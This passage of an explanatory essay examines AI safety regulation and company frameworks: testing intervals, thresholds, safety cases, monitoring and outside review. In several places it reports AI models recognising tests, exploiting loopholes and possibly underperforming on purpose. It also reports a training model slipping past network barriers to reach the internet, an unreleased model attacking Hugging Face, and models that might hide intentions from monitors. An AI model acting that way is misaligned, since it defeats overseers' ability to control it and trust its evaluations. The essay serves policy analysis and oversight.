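One objection is that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled concept when experts don't agree on what it is. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, also has a category called systemic risks, but it uses the term for effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Governments commissioned the series at the Bletchley summit, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report puts all four risks that the EU's Code singles out as systemic in other categories: cyberattacks, manipulation and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

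In the EU, the label decides which companies have extra duties and what they test for. A company with limited time will test the four named risks most thoroughly, because it has to, and may give less attention to dangers that the drafters did not think of. The Code also asks companies to consider other risks, including those to economic security and from concentration of power, but leaves more to their judgement in these cases. Companies may also shape the definitions to suit themselves. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for AI developers, acknowledged that regulators who rely on industry expertise may end up favouring industry.

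The usual reply is that lawmakers can't wait for agreement. Anderljung and colleagues write that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", because building a regulatory system takes a long time and AI advances quickly. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious and make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective measures by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive evidence.

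Evidence from testing may also be getting harder to obtain. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

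The reply is convincing as a defence of provisional rules. It is reasonable to let companies challenge the presumption, and to let the Commission change the threshold without a new law, when nobody knows where the danger begins. But these tools work only if officials revise them. The drafting experts called for a review of the threshold in July 2025, and it had not changed a year later.

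## Company safety frameworks and tests for dangerous abilities

AI companies had written safety rules for themselves before the EU drafted its Code of Practice. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre for AI policy, describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU's rules and for state laws in California and New York. In each framework, a company names some dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has one. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, provided that the tests detect it in time.

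Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out much of the reasoning in May 2023 in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to find out whether a model could do extreme harm and whether it would be inclined to. They listed nine abilities to test for, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and developing AI. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how tightly to guard its parameters. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that some abilities might appear only in larger models than the ones tested, and that people might trust a reassuring result too much.

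### Tests at every fourfold increase

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy based its AI Safety Levels (ASL) loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). ASL-2 covered the models of the day, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying themselves without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

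Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's parameters against theft by criminals and terrorists, and it would pause training if those protections were not ready. It could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Thorough tests take time, so a developer cannot stop training at the exact point where a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic therefore planned tests that would give a warning before that point. It would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts more efficient methods as extra compute, so using twice the compute with a method that is twice as efficient increases it fourfold.

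The alarm was meant to go off at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units, so that the alarm level is 100. In the worst case, the company tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396. The alarm then goes off while the model is still below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5, and training can continue while staff finish the tests.

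Setting the alarm at 100, however, requires knowing how the ability will develop between 100 and 600. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. In version 2 of the policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

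### What an interval can miss

A test is in time only if it is run after an ability becomes detectable and before it becomes dangerous. Let *w* be the factor by which effective compute increases between those two points. If tests are run at every fourfold increase in effective compute, at least one must fall in the gap when *w* is 4 or more. If *w* is smaller and the timing of the tests is random, the chance that one falls in the gap is ln *w* / ln 4.

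| Increase in effective compute from first sign to danger | Chance that a fourfold test falls in the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 100% |
| 4 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 1.25 times | 16% |

GPT-3's arithmetic shows how knowing what to look for can give a developer early warning. In the 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues, three-digit addition appeared at 2.3×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and four-to-five-digit addition at 3.1×10<sup>23</sup>, about 13 times as much compute. If adding longer numbers were dangerous, a developer might test at each fourfold increase in compute, at 2.3×10<sup>22</sup>, 9.2×10<sup>22</sup> and 3.7×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A developer who treated three-digit addition as a warning sign would get a weak signal from the first test, well before the dangerous ability appeared.

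A developer who tested only the longer sums might have seen nothing at the first two tests, and the ability would have appeared at 3.1×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, before the third test was due. Nobody knows what the second test would have shown, because OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model of that size. If accuracy per digit rose evenly from 43% to 93%, the second test would have shown a score of about 34% on three-digit sums, a clear warning of the 80% reached at 3.1×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the improvement came all at once after 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the second test would not have detected it.

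Fourfold tests therefore catch abilities that grow gradually or follow a known, easier skill, but they can miss a steep rise with no known precursor. A score that falls before it rises, as PaLM's did on the betting questions of Hindsight Neglect, could reassure a developer shortly before the rise.

Effective compute is also hard to measure. In 2023, Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set, but OpenAI's o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o at the same pre-training loss. Measured by loss, effective compute had not increased, so only the calendar rule would have required a new test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, used calendar time because the company had no measure for improvements made after pre-training. Models can improve a lot in six months at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, they grow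 about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

Google DeepMind gave early warning a more formal role in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. It planned "early warning evaluations" with an alert level that would show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. It aimed to run them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. To give warning in time at the sixfold interval, the alert level must be reached with at least six times less effective compute than the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for hacking but, according to the company, not the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. A separate alert level lets staff act before a model is dangerous, but setting it still requires a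 forecast.

### Arguing that an ability is absent

From version 2 onwards, Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed set of tests to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its staff had to make a case that the model was far enough below it. In version 2.2, Anthropic required four things:

1. A map of the most likely ways for someone to cause the harm, with reasons to think that no important one is missing.
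2. Tests showing that the model lacks the skills those attacks would need.
3. Evidence that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get useful results, even from versions without safety training.
4. An informal forecast of how much the results will improve before the next full round of tests.

If staff could not make this case, Anthropic's policy was to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so uncertainty would lead to stronger safeguards.

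The third requirement matters because a strong model can look weak if it is tested poorly. Anthropic found that some of its tests in the policy's first year had not used chain-of-thought prompting or had not taken the best of several attempts. By then, researchers had known for about two years how much chain-of-thought prompting could help. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

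Biology tests had the opposite problem, because models became too good at them. A low score on a test of laboratory knowledge is evidence that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can, since making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests, leaving the company in a "zone of ambiguity" where it cannot argue that the risk is either low or high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

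As a precaution, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Acting as though a model is dangerous was practical at this level but may not be possible at higher ones. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that nobody can yet meet the strictest standard for protecting a model's parameters, the one meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

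Ruling out that a model can do AI research is even harder. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy required a comparable analysis only for models over the threshold.

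By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had changed the threshold to compressing two years of AI progress into one. The model's gains were above the previous trend, but Anthropic argued in the system card that the model was still below the threshold because the gains had causes other than AI speeding up research. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outsiders cannot check the argument because it depends on research advances that Anthropic has not published.

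Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also argues from experience with earlier models. If one of them had been pursuing dangerous goals of its own, staff and customers would probably have noticed signs, and Anthropic built Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way. The report gives this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. The argument is least useful when a model improves a lot, which is also when a developer most needs reassurance. Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

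### Dangers outside the list

A company can promise safeguards only for abilities it has thought of. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the risks it covers. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement met all five. OpenAI put other risks, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests or copy themselves, on a research list until it could develop better tests. Requiring risks to be measurable is practical, but it leaves the least understood dangers with the fewest rules.

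Which abilities a company lists in its safety policy can matter a lot, as hacking shows. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, only a promise to keep assessing it, because the company was unsure what level would be dangerous and thought the same skills might help defenders. Version 3 has no hacking threshold either. Anthropic still chose to test Mythos Preview for hacking and restrict its release, though no hacking threshold required it to.

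OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development for one at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pause was partly a response to the Astra finding and partly to the July attack on Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model.

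In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests would not be comprehensive and concentrated on the dangers it expected to appear first. The usual remedy is to add open-ended testing and to monitor what models do. Monitoring can detect harmful behaviour that nobody had written a test for, but only after the behaviour has started.

### What version 3 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The main reason, according to the policy, is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models.

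| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every 3 months | Full tests after a fourfold increase or 6 months of other improvements | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses of much more capable models |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | Informal forecasts | No set figure |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Use temporary protections, or restrict release and training | Delay is mandatory only in certain competitive situations |

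Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, requires the company to delay a highly capable model in two narrow situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases, the company "would strongly consider" a pause. Risk reports have to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so the company now relies more on public explanation and less on fixed consequences.

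Anthropic also writes that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4, a company's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, which is too wide to show whether progress has doubled in speed.

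### Safety cases and use by staff

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use them. A capability threshold depends mainly on what a model can do, while a safety case can also rely on what the model is inclined to do and what would stop it from causing harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", partly because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

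OpenAI's guidelines cover the reinforcement learning stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as removing tasks that reward cheating and keeping tamper-proof records of what models do. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise a test, and to stop if the rate passes a set limit. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are of little use in a safety case.

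OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the approach in November to the model's whole life, which has three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave in the research stage, so it relies on isolation and monitoring there. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

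Staff use of a model needs its own review because the model can do damage inside a company before its release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. With that access, isolation protects less, and the company depends more on the model's behaviour and on live monitoring.

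Anthropic did something similar, on a smaller scale, with Mythos Preview. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before making the model widely available to staff. The review found no reason to stop, and staff began using an early version six weeks before the company published its full results. A day is enough to catch obvious bad behaviour but too short to reveal everything a model can do. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models.

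OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. If each of two independent layers misses 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1%. But the layers may fail together. A model that can hide its intentions from testers may also hide them from the system that monitors its reasoning, in which case monitoring would add little.

### Before training or after the evidence

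Supporters of thresholds argue that safeguards should depend on evidence of danger, because strict ones take computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and its new security standards have delayed research, as Help Net Security reports. Applying the same measures to every model would slow work on harmless ones. Thresholds also give staff a deadline. Anthropic says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard in its policy led it to build better filters.

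Critics respond that a company that cannot predict its models' abilities cannot promise to have safeguards ready in time. They think it should have to show that a training run is safe before starting it. That is hard to do for a model that does not exist yet, since forecasts from smaller models cover only known abilities. But the company could assume that the model will be able to hack and deceive, and show that even such a model could not escape or be stolen. It would then need to trust its containment, but not to predict which abilities will appear.

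OpenAI has moved some way towards this by cutting frontier training off from the internet. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration mistake to get past the network barriers and gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now has a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Its call for documentation applies to continuing reinforcement learning, so a company could still complete pre-training without that documentation.

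Critics also complain that companies move thresholds as their models reach them. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-copying into a "checkpoint" that triggers more tests instead of automatic safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against theft by employees with deep access to its systems. It replaced its threshold for AI research two weeks after saying it was hard to show that Opus 4.6 fell below it. OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

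The companies gave a reason for each change. Anthropic concluded that self-copying at the original level did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards. It also argued that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to obtain stolen parameters. OpenAI describes its rewrite as part of a general tightening. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, wrote that he expected the retreat from "hard commitments" to upset people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments.

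Some revisions are hard to classify as stricter or looser. Version 3.0's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 is stricter in that it requires only damage comparable to COVID-19. But it also requires that the model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This may be harder than giving significant help, which would make the policy looser.

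The company that wants to release a model also sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. This conflict of interest remains even when there are good reasons for individual changes. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a model passes the threshold for automated research and the public risk report leaves out important information, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one.

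OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether monitors would detect attempts to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements do not give evaluators the same access as employees, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.
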